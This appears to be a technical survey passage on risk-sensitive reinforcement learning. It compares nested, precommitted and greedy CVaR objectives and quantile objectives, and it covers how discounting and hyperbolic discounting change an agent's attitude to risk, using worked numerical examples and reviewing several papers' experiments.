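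The gap grows with the number of steps. For 100 tosses, the whole-return CVaR at 50% is about 46, while the nested CVaR is still 0. An agent that maximises the nested CVaR would give up all 100 tosses for a sure payment of 0.01.

Nesting can also make an agent too optimistic, as Lim and Malik point out. Suppose a prize of 1 requires passing two tests, each with a 70% chance of success. The agent has a 51% chance of missing the prize, so the worst half of outcomes are all 0 and the CVaR of the whole return is 0. But the worst half of the second test's outcomes includes some successes, so its nested CVaR is (0.2 × 1)/0.5 = 0.4, and the value at the first test is then (0.2 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.16. A nested CVaR is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the CVaR of the return at the same level.

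### Choosing greedily from a learned distribution

Distributional agents that choose actions by the CVaR of a learned return distribution, Z(s, a), commonly use the same rule inside the backup:

Z(s, a) ← distribution of r + γZ(s′, a′), where a′ has the highest CVaR in state s′

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) combined a rule of this kind with an exploration bonus and reported that the combination found CVaR-optimal policies faster than existing methods in several simulations. Lim and Malik later proved that the greedy rule can miss both the best whole-return CVaR and the best nested CVaR, even if the best policy needs no memory.

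Their proof uses small decision problems, which the following numbers make concrete. A game has up to two draws. Each draw wins 1 with probability 30%, and the game ends at the first win. Playing to the end returns 0 with probability 49% and 1 with probability 51%, so its whole-return CVaR at 60% is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.60 = 0.18. Its nested CVaR is 0, since each draw fails 70% of the time. The agent can also take a sure 0.05 instead of drawing. The best choice depends on the objective, and the greedy agent's choice also depends on when the offer comes:

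| Agent | 0.05 offered before the first draw | 0.05 offered only after a failed first draw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-return CVaR | Draws | Draws |
| Nested CVaR | Takes 0.05 | Takes 0.05 |
| Greedy on the learned distribution | Draws | Takes 0.05 |

The greedy agent goes wrong in the last column even if its distributions are perfectly accurate. After a failed draw, the second draw has a 70% chance of ending with nothing, so the agent scores it at 0 and takes the 0.05. Measured from the start, that plan has a CVaR of only 0.05, because the first draw fails in 70% of episodes and these make up all of the worst 60%. At a fixed point of the greedy update, each decision maximises the CVaR of the return that follows it, given the later decisions, but the decisions together need not maximise any measure of the return from the start.

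Lim and Malik's correction uses the formula that expresses CVaR as an optimisation over a number c, whose best value is the α-quantile of the return. Their agent starts with that quantile as its threshold s, updates it to (s − r)/γ after every reward r, and chooses the action that minimises the expected shortfall, E max(s − Z, 0). The threshold is a form of stock. In the game, the 60% quantile of playing to the end is 1, and the threshold is still 1 after a failed draw. Taking the sure 0.05 would fall short of the threshold by 0.95, and drawing again would fall short by 0.7 on average, so the agent draws again.

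Lim and Malik prove that if the best policy is unique and depends only on the present state, an agent with the correct distributions for that policy will follow it. They leave open whether learning always reaches those distributions, and the game shows how it can fail to. An agent that expects to take the 0.05 after a failed draw computes a 60% quantile of 0.05. Against that threshold, taking the 0.05 has no shortfall and the second draw has an expected shortfall of 0.035, so the agent takes the 0.05, as it expected to. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticises the lack of a convergence proof and the restriction to CVaR, and proposes a different algorithm that it says converges for all kinds of risk measures.

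The correction helped in Lim and Malik's 2022 experiments. One task had three successive choices between a reward with a higher mean and one with a lower variance. In the last choice, the greedy agent took the lower-variance reward at every CVaR level below about 83%, although the higher-mean reward was better down to about 63%. In option trading on ten large US stocks, the corrected agent had a better CVaR than the greedy one, especially at low levels. On the Atari game Asterix, a greedy agent trained for the 25% CVaR had a worse 25% CVaR than a risk-neutral agent, though Lim and Malik tested only three training runs and warn that longer training could change the result. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) still cites their negative theorem against greedy methods.

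### Rescaled values

Some agents become risk-sensitive through a device meant for something else. Neural networks have trouble fitting values that range from single digits to many thousands, so designers often compress the values with an increasing, invertible function h. The network stores Q̃ = h(Q), and each backup undoes the compression, adds the reward and compresses again:

Q̃(s, a) ← average of h( r + γ · h⁻¹( max over a′ of Q̃(s′, a′) ) )

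Van Hasselt and colleagues studied updates of this kind in 2019, in *General non-linear Bellman equations*. In units of reward, the value of the chosen action at the fixed point is

V(s) = h⁻¹( E h(r + γV(s′)) )

This is the certainty equivalent under the utility function h, applied at every step. If nothing is random, h and h⁻¹ cancel and the agent learns ordinary values. Otherwise, a concave h makes the agent risk-averse, even if the designer didn't intend it. For example, if h is the square root, the network stores a 50% chance of 10,000 and a 50% chance of nothing as 50, which converts back to 2,500 instead of the expected value of 5,000.

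The nested value again differs from the value found by applying the utility to the whole return. With a square-root utility, the second toss has a certainty equivalent of 0.25. The first toss then leads to 1.25 or 0.25, with a certainty equivalent of 0.65. An agent that maximises E √G values the same two tosses at 0.73.

### Plans that an agent abandons

An objective is time-consistent if the plan that is best at the start is still best at every later decision. Hyperbolic discounting is a well-known source of inconsistency, in which preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows that CVaR can cause similar reversals without discounting.

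In one example, an agent maximises CVaR at 10%, the average return over the worst tenth of outcomes. If it moves right from the first state, it gets 2 with probability 90% and otherwise arrives in state B. There it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. Evaluated from the first state, a plan to take the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0, because the worst tenth of outcomes is all zeros. With a plan to gamble, the worst tenth contains a 9% probability of 1 and a 1% probability of −2, so the CVaR is (0.09 − 0.02)/0.1 = 0.7, and the agent plans to gamble. Once it is in B and evaluates CVaR again, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is all −2, so it takes the sure 0 instead.

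At the start, everything that could happen in B made up the worst tenth of outcomes, so the agent judged the gamble by its mean. In B it looks at only the worst tenth of what remains. Gagne and Dayan compare three ways to handle this:

- **Fixed CVaR** applies the same α in every state to the distribution of what remains. This is the greedy rule of the distributional agents, and it abandons the plan.
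- **Precommitted CVaR** maximises the CVaR seen from the start. One way to implement it is to change α after every event. In the example, α rises from 10% to 100% on reaching B, so the agent carries out its gamble.
- **Nested CVaR** applies the same α at every step to the CVaR of what follows. It is time-consistent because it never judges a later choice by a different standard.

Nested CVaR has this consistency, but it can make the agent excessively cautious. Gagne and Dayan add a chain of three events to state B, each with probability 10%, that ends in a loss of 5. From the start, the chance of that loss is 1 in 10,000. But nested CVaR uses the worst tenth of outcomes at every step, so the value of −5 carries back from the last step to the first. The agent therefore prefers a sure loss of 4 to a path that gives a reward of 2 nine times out of ten.

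Their simulations put the three agents in a small gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves left or right. Leaving on the right pays 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and any move may slip the agent down a row. Falling off the bottom costs 15, and moving right is twice as likely to cause a slip as moving left. With α = 18%:

- the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row beside the drop;
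- the fixed agent sets out to the right but turns back if it slips to a lower row;
- the nested agent goes left from the start and accepts the loss of 2.

A precommitted agent that began in the bottom row with α = 18% would go left, but one that has slipped there from the top goes right, because its position is already part of the bad tail it planned for at the start. The three methods differ less at higher and lower values of α, and become identical at the extremes, where CVaR is the mean or the worst case. Gagne and Dayan computed the precommitted results by working backwards over a grid of α values. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* later showed that this approach can miss the best CVaR policy however fine the grid.

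These are predictions about agents, and Gagne and Dayan had no data to test which method people follow. They reanalysed data from 792 participants in a task with two successive choices and slowly changing odds. A CVaR model fitted 40% of them better than a model based on means, and many of these had an α below 20%. Such participants tended to stay with a familiar option, which had been interpreted as habit or slow learning under models without risk aversion. The task was too simple to distinguish between fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR, which fitted the data equally well.

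### Whether to commit or to nest

Precommitment is the natural choice for someone who cares about the total return. For example, the average over the worst 10% of episodes is a whole-return objective, and by definition no other policy scores higher on it than the precommitted one. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) also finds whole-return measures easier to interpret. A nested CVaR of 0.16 is not the average of any particular set of episodes. A machine that only executes a stored policy will also keep to the plan in state B, because it does not reconsider its choice there.

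The case for nesting is strongest when someone will reconsider the plan partway through an episode. The precommitted agent at the edge of the drop takes a risk it would refuse if it had started there, because the plan weighs that risk against better outcomes in episodes that did not happen. A person who takes over at that point has little reason to follow the plan. Nesting removes this dependence on outcomes that did not happen. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes, the optimal policy then needs only the current state, though the risk of poor outcomes compounds at every step.

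Because of compounding, a nested value also depends on how many steps the designer divides the problem into. A 51% chance of a return of 1 has a CVaR of 0.18 at the 60% level if it is resolved in a single draw. If it is resolved in two draws, each with a 30% chance of success, and a single success gives the 1, the nested CVaR is 0, although the distribution of the return is the same. The designer therefore has to choose α for a particular step length. An α that suits hourly decisions will make the agent much more cautious if it starts deciding every minute.

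Economists have studied nested objectives of a related kind as recursive preferences. In the late 1970s David Kreps and Evan Porteus described agents who care when uncertainty is resolved as well as what they receive. In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin gave such preferences a widely used form, in which the value of consuming c now and facing an uncertain later value V′ is

V = [ (1 − γ) · c^ρ + γ · (E V′^a)^(ρ/a) ]^(1/ρ)

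The number a sets the attitude to risk, and ρ sets the willingness to shift consumption between dates. The two must be equal under an expected sum of utilities. Here they can differ, so an agent can dislike risk strongly and still not mind uneven consumption over time.

When the nonlinearity is applied at every step, the value of a reward sequence can depend on when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose ρ = 1 and a = ½, and ignore the discounting weights. The agent then adds each reward to the square-root certainty equivalent of what follows. It will receive 9 in the next round, then either 16 or 0 in the round after, depending on a coin toss. If it learns the result of the toss only after receiving the 9, the toss is worth 4 and the whole sequence 13. If it learns the result before receiving the 9, it has an even chance of a total of 25 or 9, which is worth 16. The agent would therefore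 give up as much as 3 to learn the result early, even though it cannot act on the information. An agent that maximises E √G values both cases at 16 because its objective depends only on the total.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the agent. People often want to learn the outcome early, so a model of people may need recursive preferences. If a machine's user cares only about the final total, any reward the machine gives up for information that cannot change its actions is wasted.

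### Quantile objectives in 2026

Two recent papers deal with the same conflict for quantiles, which lack the independence property that backward calculation requires. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) optimises the quantile of the whole return. Its algorithm learns the transition probabilities from experience and allows policies that depend on the full history. At each state it stores every return distribution that some later policy could produce, and it applies the risk measure only once, to the distributions available at the start.

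Quantiles can jump, which makes them hard to learn from limited data. The algorithm therefore plans with a buffered quantile, the average of the quantiles between levels τ − β and τ, where τ is the target level and β is the width of the buffer. The proposed schedule starts at β = τ, where the buffered quantile is CVaR at level τ, and shrinks the buffer as β = τ/log(e + t), where t counts episodes. Once the buffer is narrow enough, the buffered and exact quantiles agree.

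Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. This guarantee takes longer to become useful when the return distribution has a smaller gap, defined as the smallest distance, over all policies, between τ and the probability that the return falls below the τ-quantile. If τ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, the buffer needs about 22,000 episodes to become narrow enough. If the gap is 0.001, it needs about e¹⁰⁰ episodes. A lower bound shows that small gaps make the problem hard for every algorithm, but this bound grows only in proportion to one over the gap.

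Computing the exact quantile of the return is also PP-hard, even with a single action and two states. This makes it at least as hard as every problem in PP, a class that contains NP. The number of stored distributions can also grow exponentially. The experiments used an approximation of the exact planner that discards some of these distributions, so the guarantee does not cover the tested program.

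In September 2026, Alipour-vaezi and Khodadadian replaced the planner with neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives*. Their stated goal is still the quantile of the whole return, but their agent chooses each action by the buffered quantile of the remaining return, with the same τ at every step. They say this stepwise proxy does not guarantee the best quantile for the episode. The network also receives the reward collected so far. With exact estimates, this input would not change which action the agent chooses, because adding a known amount to every outcome shifts the buffered quantile of every action equally. To plan correctly, the agent would also have to update the quantile level.

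Their main test problem shows how much worse the proxy can do. A seller starts with an offer of 5 and can wait for up to nine new ones, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 24. Accepting an offer ends the episode, and a seller who accepts nothing gets 0. For τ = 0.1, the best whole-return policy holds out for 19 or more throughout. It fails to sell with probability (19/25)⁹ ≈ 8.5%, so the 10% quantile of the sale is 19. The stepwise rule instead applies the 10% quantile afresh at each decision. With one offer to come, waiting is worth only 2 under this rule, so the seller accepts almost anything, which makes waiting worth less at earlier decisions too. Solved exactly and without a buffer, the stepwise rule accepts any new offer of 10 or more from the start, and the 10% quantile of its sale is 10.

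The trained networks did not reproduce either solution. In the one run shown for τ = 0.1, the agent held out for 16 at the second decision but rejected offers of 1 to 9 in the final period, when no more offers could come. Over 2,000 episodes, with sale prices rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the neural agent's 10% quantile fell short of the best possible by an average of 0.27 per episode. The shortfall was 0.29 for PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises expected return, and 0.014 for the August method. At τ = 0.9 the neural agent's advantage over PPO was clearer, with a shortfall of 0.05 compared with 0.09. All these averages come from three training runs.

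## What does discounting do to an agent's attitude to risk?

Without discounting, an agent with exponential utility treats a gamble the same way no matter when it occurs. With discounting, it becomes less sensitive to risk as the episode goes on, even though its utility function never changes. The best policy therefore depends on time as well as state.

### Risk aversion that fades

Suppose the agent has collected a discounted total of w in its first t steps. Let G_t be the return from that point on, discounted back only to step t. The whole return is then w + γᵗG_t, and

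exp(βG) = exp(βw) · exp(βγᵗG_t)

The first factor again does not affect the agent's choice, and the second is the exponential utility of G_t with coefficient βγᵗ. An agent that applies a fixed β to the whole return therefore acts at step t as if its coefficient were βγᵗ. The coefficient falls to about a tenth of its starting value after 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 229 steps at γ = 0.99.

The table shows how an agent with β = −0.1 and γ = 0.9 values an even chance of 16 or 0 at different steps, in units of reward at that step.

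| Steps since the start | Effective coefficient | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 5.09 |
| 5 | −0.059 | 6.18 |
| 10 | −0.035 | 6.90 |
| 22 | −0.010 | 7.69 |
| 40 | −0.001 | 7.95 |

If the alternative is a sure 7, the agent takes the 7 up to step 10 and the gamble from step 11 onwards. A stationary policy has to make the same choice each time, so it cannot be optimal here. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* notes that a risk-neutral agent, by contrast, always has an optimal stationary policy. Stratton Jaquette showed in 1976 that the best policy under exponential utility of a discounted return can change with time. In 1987, Chung and Sobel took an approach to the problem that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe as more general, based on fixed-point theorems for the whole distribution of the discounted return.

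Over a finite horizon, the agent can still work backwards on the original states if it keeps track of the step number:

V_t(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · (1/β_{t+1}) · log E exp(β_{t+1}V_{t+1}(s′)) ], with β_{t+1} = βγ^{t+1}

Unlike in the undiscounted equation that Marthe and colleagues give, the coefficient here shrinks at every step.

With other utility functions, an agent can lose its risk aversion because discounting shrinks later stakes relative to the reward it has already collected. An agent with square-root utility and no past reward values the 16-or-0 gamble at 4 at every step, because scaling all the outcomes by the same factor does not change how a square root ranks them. If the agent collected 9 at the start and γ = 0.9, that 9 is equivalent to a reward of 91 at step 22. The agent then values the gamble at 7.84, compared with 7 if it does not discount.

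### Planning without a last step

If an episode can go on forever, there is no last step from which to work backwards. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) handles this by using the fact that the risk coefficient fades over time. Its method first finds the best risk-neutral policy, which is stationary. It then uses that policy from some planning horizon T onwards and works backwards from T with the correct coefficient at each earlier step.

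The loss from switching is small if T is large enough. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, prove a bound for more general discounting. For an ordinary discount factor and rewards that span a range Δ, the loss in certainty equivalent is at most

|β| · Δ² · γ^{2T} / (8(1 − γ)²)

At β = −0.1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1, an agent that switches at once could lose up to 1.25 on a return that spans a range of 10, but it loses at most 0.012 if it switches after 22 steps. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also uses discounted problems of finite length with a separate decision rule for each step, and notes that a long enough finite problem can approximate an infinite one.

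Another approach is to look for a good stationary policy, even though it may not be the best policy overall. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, base two learning algorithms on an equation that Evan Porteus studied in 1975. This equation has the same form as the one above, but its coefficient stays the same at every step. Repeated updates converge to a single fixed point, and some stationary policy achieves that fixed point.

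Thoppe and colleagues' central theorem states that this fixed point equals the exponential utility of the discounted return, and that the resulting policy is the best stationary one. The equality fails in a small example. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a single reward of 1 arrives after two steps with probability one half. With a coefficient of −4 on the whole return, the expected value of exp(−4G) is 0.684, a certainty equivalent of 0.095. The fixed point is 0.753, a certainty equivalent of 0.071. The values differ because the uncertainty is resolved on the second transition, where the fading coefficient is −1 and the constant one is −2. The algorithms therefore optimise a nested objective rather than the exponential utility of the discounted return.

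Thoppe and colleagues' example shows how far the resulting policies can differ. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a reward of 1 with a 1% chance of falling into a state that gives a reward of −10 at every later step. At γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent takes the risk every time. With a constant coefficient of −0.1, taking the risk is worth −47.59, so the agent always plays safe. If the coefficient instead starts at −0.1 and fades towards 0, the agent plays safe for 38 steps and then takes the risk at every step. This adds only about 0.009 to its certainty equivalent at the start, so restricting the agent to a stationary policy loses little here.

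The learning method is useful even if its objective is a nested one. One observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of an average, but not of the logarithm of an average. The first algorithm therefore keeps a separate running estimate of the average inside the logarithm and updates it faster than the values. Thoppe and colleagues prove that the values converge with probability one. If the algorithm can draw samples for any state and action, the error shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of updates. The second algorithm learns the exponentials directly and needs only one set of estimates. It also converges, but Thoppe and colleagues prove a rate only for a one-dimensional version.

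### A discount is not a chance of ending

Textbooks often interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues after each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that every policy has the same expected return whether the agent discounts by γ or doesn't discount but faces a probability 1 − γ of the episode ending at each step. This equivalence breaks when f is nonlinear, because discounting reduces a reward by a known factor, while possible termination makes it uncertain whether the agent receives the reward at all.

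Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.5. Its discounted return is always 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⋯ = 2, with a square-root utility of 1.414. If the process instead continues with probability 0.5 after each reward, the agent gets n rewards with probability 1/2ⁿ. The mean is still 2, but the expected square root is

√1/2 + √2/4 + √3/8 + ⋯ ≈ 1.347

The certainty equivalent of the random ending is about 1.815, so the agent would give up as much as 0.185 of return to replace the random ending with a discount. An agent that maximises the expected square of its return has the opposite preference, because its objective is 6 with the random ending and 4 with the discount. For a risk-seeking agent with exponential utility, the random ending has infinite value once β reaches log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the discounted return is still worth 2.

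The gap is larger for a single distant prize. With γ = 0.9, a prize of 16 that arrives after ten steps has a discounted value of 5.58. If the agent instead has a 35% chance of surviving to collect the full 16, its certainty equivalent with a square-root utility is 1.95.

The two models also differ in that risk aversion fades over time with discounting but not with random termination. If the episode can end at random and the agent doesn't discount, a late reward adds as much to the return as an early one of the same size, so under exponential utility an agent that has survived to step t still acts with coefficient β. A designer who uses γ to represent breakdown or death should therefore put that event into the transition probabilities instead.

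### Other ways of weighing the future

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Fedus and colleagues cite evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce preference reversals. Fedus and colleagues give the example of choosing between $1 million today and $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today, but would choose the larger sum if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. With k = 0.2 per day, tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth only $917,000 today, so the agent takes the $1 million. When the dates are a year away, the two offers are worth about $13,500 and $14,800 today, so the agent prefers the larger sum. With a fixed γ, an extra day always multiplies the value by the same factor, so the preference never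 changes.

Moghimi and colleagues developed a method for any discount weights d_t that start at 1 and never increase. With these weights, an agent with exponential utility acts at step t with risk coefficient βd_t. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05, the coefficient falls to about a tenth of its initial value after 180 steps.

Their method works backwards from a known last step. For every combination of state and stock at each step, it reconstructs the distribution of the total return that each action would give, as seen from the start, and picks the action whose distribution scores best on the original objective. They prove that the resulting policy is optimal if the objective has a form of the independence property, as every expected utility does. For CVaR and similar measures, the method also searches over the starting value of the stock. The policy must depend on the step number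 because the discount for one more step, d_{t+1}/d_t, changes with time.

A gridworld shows how discounting and risk aversion interact. The agent starts in a corner and can only move up or right. Six cells on the diagonal end the episode, and reaching cell n takes 2n moves. Each of these cells gives one of two equally likely rewards, except cell 4, which always gives 20. The table lists the value of each cell from the start, with discount weights of 0.8ᵗ or 1/(1 + t).

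| Agent and discount | 1: 40 or 0 | 2: 70 or 0 | 3: 40 or 10 | 4: sure 20 | 5: 70 or 20 | 6: 40 or 30 | Best cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, exponential | 16.00 | 17.92 | 8.19 | 4.19 | 6.04 | 3.01 | 2 |
| Risk-neutral, hyperbolic | 10.00 | 8.75 | 4.17 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 2.92 | 1 |
| β = −0.5, exponential | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4.65 | 4.19 | 4.00 | 2.96 | 3 |
| β = −0.5, hyperbolic | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.90 | 2.50 | 3.23 | 2.87 | 5 |
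| β = −1.5, exponential | 0.46 | 0.46 | 3.74 | 4.19 | 3.15 | 2.88 | 4 |
| β = −1.5, hyperbolic | 0.46 | 0.46 | 2.13 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 2.79 | 6 |

The reward for cell 2 arrives at t = 3. The risk-neutral agent with exponential discounting values it at 0.8³ × 35 = 17.92. The reward for cell 5 arrives at t = 9, where the hyperbolic weight is 1/10, so its payoffs of 70 and 20 count as 7 and 2. At β = −0.5, the reward's certainty equivalent is −2 · log(½e^(−3.5) + ½e^(−1)) ≈ 3.23.

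Each of the six combinations leads to a different choice of cell. Switching to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier cell but both risk-averse agents a later one. The exponential weight falls by 36% from each cell to the next. The hyperbolic weight falls by 50% from cell 1 to cell 2, which favours the nearest prize, but by only 17% from cell 5 to cell 6. This later part of the curve mainly affects the risk-averse agents, since they have already ruled out the first two cells. At β = −0.5, an even chance of zero or a prize is never worth more than (log 2)/0.5 ≈ 1.39, however large the prize.

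### An experiment with savings

Moghimi and colleagues also trained agents to manage savings. An agent starts with 100 and chooses one of 15 portfolios each period. It can buy an early goal for 100 halfway through and a late goal for 150 at the end. When the goals were equally valuable, the agents bought the early one whenever they could afford it. The next table shows how often they bought each goal in the 30-period problem when the late goal was worth twice as much as the early one.

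| Agent | Early goal | Late goal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no discounting | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Risk-neutral, γ = 0.99 | 27.5% | 69.8% |
| Risk-neutral, hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 43.8% | 58.7% |
| 10% CVaR, no discounting | 88.9% | 6.2% |
| 10% CVaR, hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 84.2% | 8.7% |

The agents that maximised CVaR usually secured the early goal, whichever discount they used. Waiting would have risked leaving them with nothing. Their total utility was about 1,015, compared with 1,702 for the undiscounted risk-neutral agent. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

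Moghimi and colleagues interpret the hyperbolic agent's shift towards the early goal as a preference reversal that exponential discounting cannot capture. However, greater impatience between periods 15 and 30 could also explain the shift, because the comparison does not isolate the shape of the discount. A reward in period 30 has 70% of the weight of a reward in period 15 under this hyperbolic discount, but 86% under an exponential discount with γ = 0.99. An exponential discount with γ ≈ 0.976 would also give 70%.

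### When risk aversion disappears in the long run

Moghimi and colleagues prove that agents with many other utility functions also eventually become risk-neutral. This happens because discounting steadily shrinks the range of possible future reward, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short range. The proof requires bounded rewards and a smooth f whose slope stays above zero and whose second derivative is bounded over the possible returns. The square root's second derivative is unbounded near zero, so an agent with no past reward can stay risk-averse.

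The discount weights must also have a finite sum. The plain hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt) do not, so the discounted total of future rewards can be unlimited even though the weights approach zero. Steeper versions such as 1/(1 + kt)² do have a finite sum.

Under CVaR, once the agent has collected enough reward to be sure of reaching its threshold, more reward cannot improve its score, so it becomes indifferent between all actions that keep its return from falling below the threshold. Moghimi and colleagues recommend adding a small weight on the mean to break such ties. Ties can also appear earlier. In the gridworld with hyperbolic discounting, the 10% CVaR is 2.5 for both cell 4 and cell 6, so a learning agent gets no signal about which to choose.

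For problems without an end, the theoretical method follows the true preferences up to step T, then switches to a risk-neutral policy with a fixed discount factor. The general error bound for exponential utility is |β|Δ²D²/8, where D is the sum of the discount weights from T onwards. With plain hyperbolic discounting up to T and a fixed factor afterwards, D never falls below 1/k, however late the switch, so the bound always exceeds 5 at k = 0.05, β = −0.1 and Δ = 1. The bound also applies to a problem that already has the fixed factor after T, so it does not measure what the agent loses by giving up hyperbolic discounting there.

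### An agent that restarts its clock

The hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + kt) is a weighted average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1, and for k = 1 it is the plain average. The hyperbolic agent built by Fedus and colleagues therefore learns Q-values for several discount factors at once and adds them up with fixed weights.

These weights are correct only at the start of an episode. If the discount is the average of two exponentials, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, each starts with half the weight. After ten steps the first has shrunk to 0.001 and the second to 0.904, so the first should have only about 0.1% of the weight, but with fixed weights it still has half. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that hyperbolic discounting requires a policy that depends on time, and worked out the theory in continuous time. Moghimi and colleagues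 correct the weights by multiplying each by its γᵗ and rescaling, which makes the agent more patient as the episode goes on.

In the million-dollar example, an agent that keeps its original clock plans to wait for day 366 and does so. An agent that restarts its clock makes the same plan on the first day, but takes the smaller sum on day 365 because it is now immediate. Many people do the same, so restarting the clock may suit a model of impulsive choice, but not an agent that is supposed to maximise a fixed objective from the start.

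Restarting the clock also conflicts with the explanation of hyperbolic discounting that Fedus and colleagues adopt. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that 1/(1 + kt) is the chance of surviving t steps if the risk of death per step is constant but unknown, with an exponential prior of mean k. Surviving for a long time is evidence that the risk is low, so after t steps the agent should discount a reward s steps ahead by 1/(1 + k′s), with k′ = k/(1 + kt). If k = 0.05, k′ falls to about 0.008 after 100 steps, but an agent that restarts the clock ignores this evidence and still uses 0.05.

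The original experiments could not easily reveal the flaw. In Fedus and colleagues' Pathworld test, the agent makes one decision at the start and then follows a path to its end, so it never gets to revise that decision. The agent estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. On Atari games, the hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned the same set of Q-values and acted on just one of them did about as well. The gain apparently came from learning over several time scales, with no clear benefit from acting hyperbolically.

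Moghimi and colleagues compared the corrected agent with the original design on 50 Atari games, using k = 0.05 and ten discount factors. The comparisons were:

| Compared with | Games in which the corrected agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed weights, with the step number as an input | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| One discount factor, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
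| Several discount factors, acting on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

The second row is the fairest test of the correction, because both agents observe how much time has passed. It suggests that more than half of the median gain in the first row came from letting the agent observe the time. The two exponential agents in the last rows couldn't observe it either, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correction. If the corrected agent and the time-aware agent in the second row were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 would occur about 3% of the time.

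The experiment had other limits. Each result came from three training runs of 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length, and the researchers left out five especially hard games. They scored agents on clipped rewards, which hide differences in the size of rewards within a game. All the agents were risk-neutral, so the experiment did not test hyperbolic discounting combined with risk aversion.

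### Is the fading a mistake?

If the discount expresses how much later rewards are worth to the agent, then it should be less averse to risk in later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a gamble for 16 that is 22 steps away has the same stakes as a gamble for 1.6 today, and an agent with β = −0.1 is nearly indifferent to risk at that scale. Moghimi and colleagues note that in finance, the weight d_t can be the price today of a bond that pays 1 at time t. An investor who cares about risk in today's money should then worry less about a distant gamble than about an immediate one of the same nominal size.

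The case is different if the designer chose γ to make learning stable, which is common. A robot that makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99 loses nine tenths of its risk aversion in 23 seconds. A collision after a minute does as much damage as one at the start, but the objective counts it as a much smaller loss. The objective is therefore wrong for the task, even though the agent optimises it correctly.

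There is also a problem if someone reconsiders the plan partway through. An agent at step 22 that applies the original β to the return from there onwards refuses gambles that the plan tells it to accept. For this reason *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) warns that the whole-return objective can lead to plans that are not time-consistent. A designer has several ways to deal with the fading:

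- Accept it and let the policy depend on time. This optimises the stated objective, but it requires a separate rule for each step up to a planning horizon. For other utility functions, the agent also needs the stock. In the Atari experiments, using ten discount factors instead of one added less than 5% to the training time.
- Remove the discount and fix the horizon. The coefficient then stays at β. The policy still depends on how many decisions are left, and a long horizon makes learning slower and less stable. Keeping γ just below 1 has a similar cost: to retain 90% of the coefficient after 1,000 steps, γ must be about 0.9999.
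- Model termination directly. This keeps the coefficient constant if γ stood for a chance of ending, but the agent now treats the ending itself as a risk. The designer also has to check that exponential utilities remain finite.
- Use a nested objective with a constant coefficient. One stationary policy is then optimal from every state, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* notes, and the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. In exchange, the agent no longer maximises a utility of its total return, and its caution depends on the step length.

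## How does the number of decisions left change the gambles an agent takes?

Without discounting, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Under some objectives, the number of decisions left can still change which gambles an agent accepts, because it determines how much time the agent has to recover from a loss or make use of a gain.

An agent with exponential utility makes the same choice in a repeated, independent gamble however many rounds are left, because rewards from other rounds do not change how it ranks its options. The certainty equivalent of n plays is n times that of one play, so an agent that refuses a bet once also refuses 100 plays of it. The number of shifts left mattered in the workshop only because running the machine fast could break it for later shifts.

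### A hundred plays of a bet refused once

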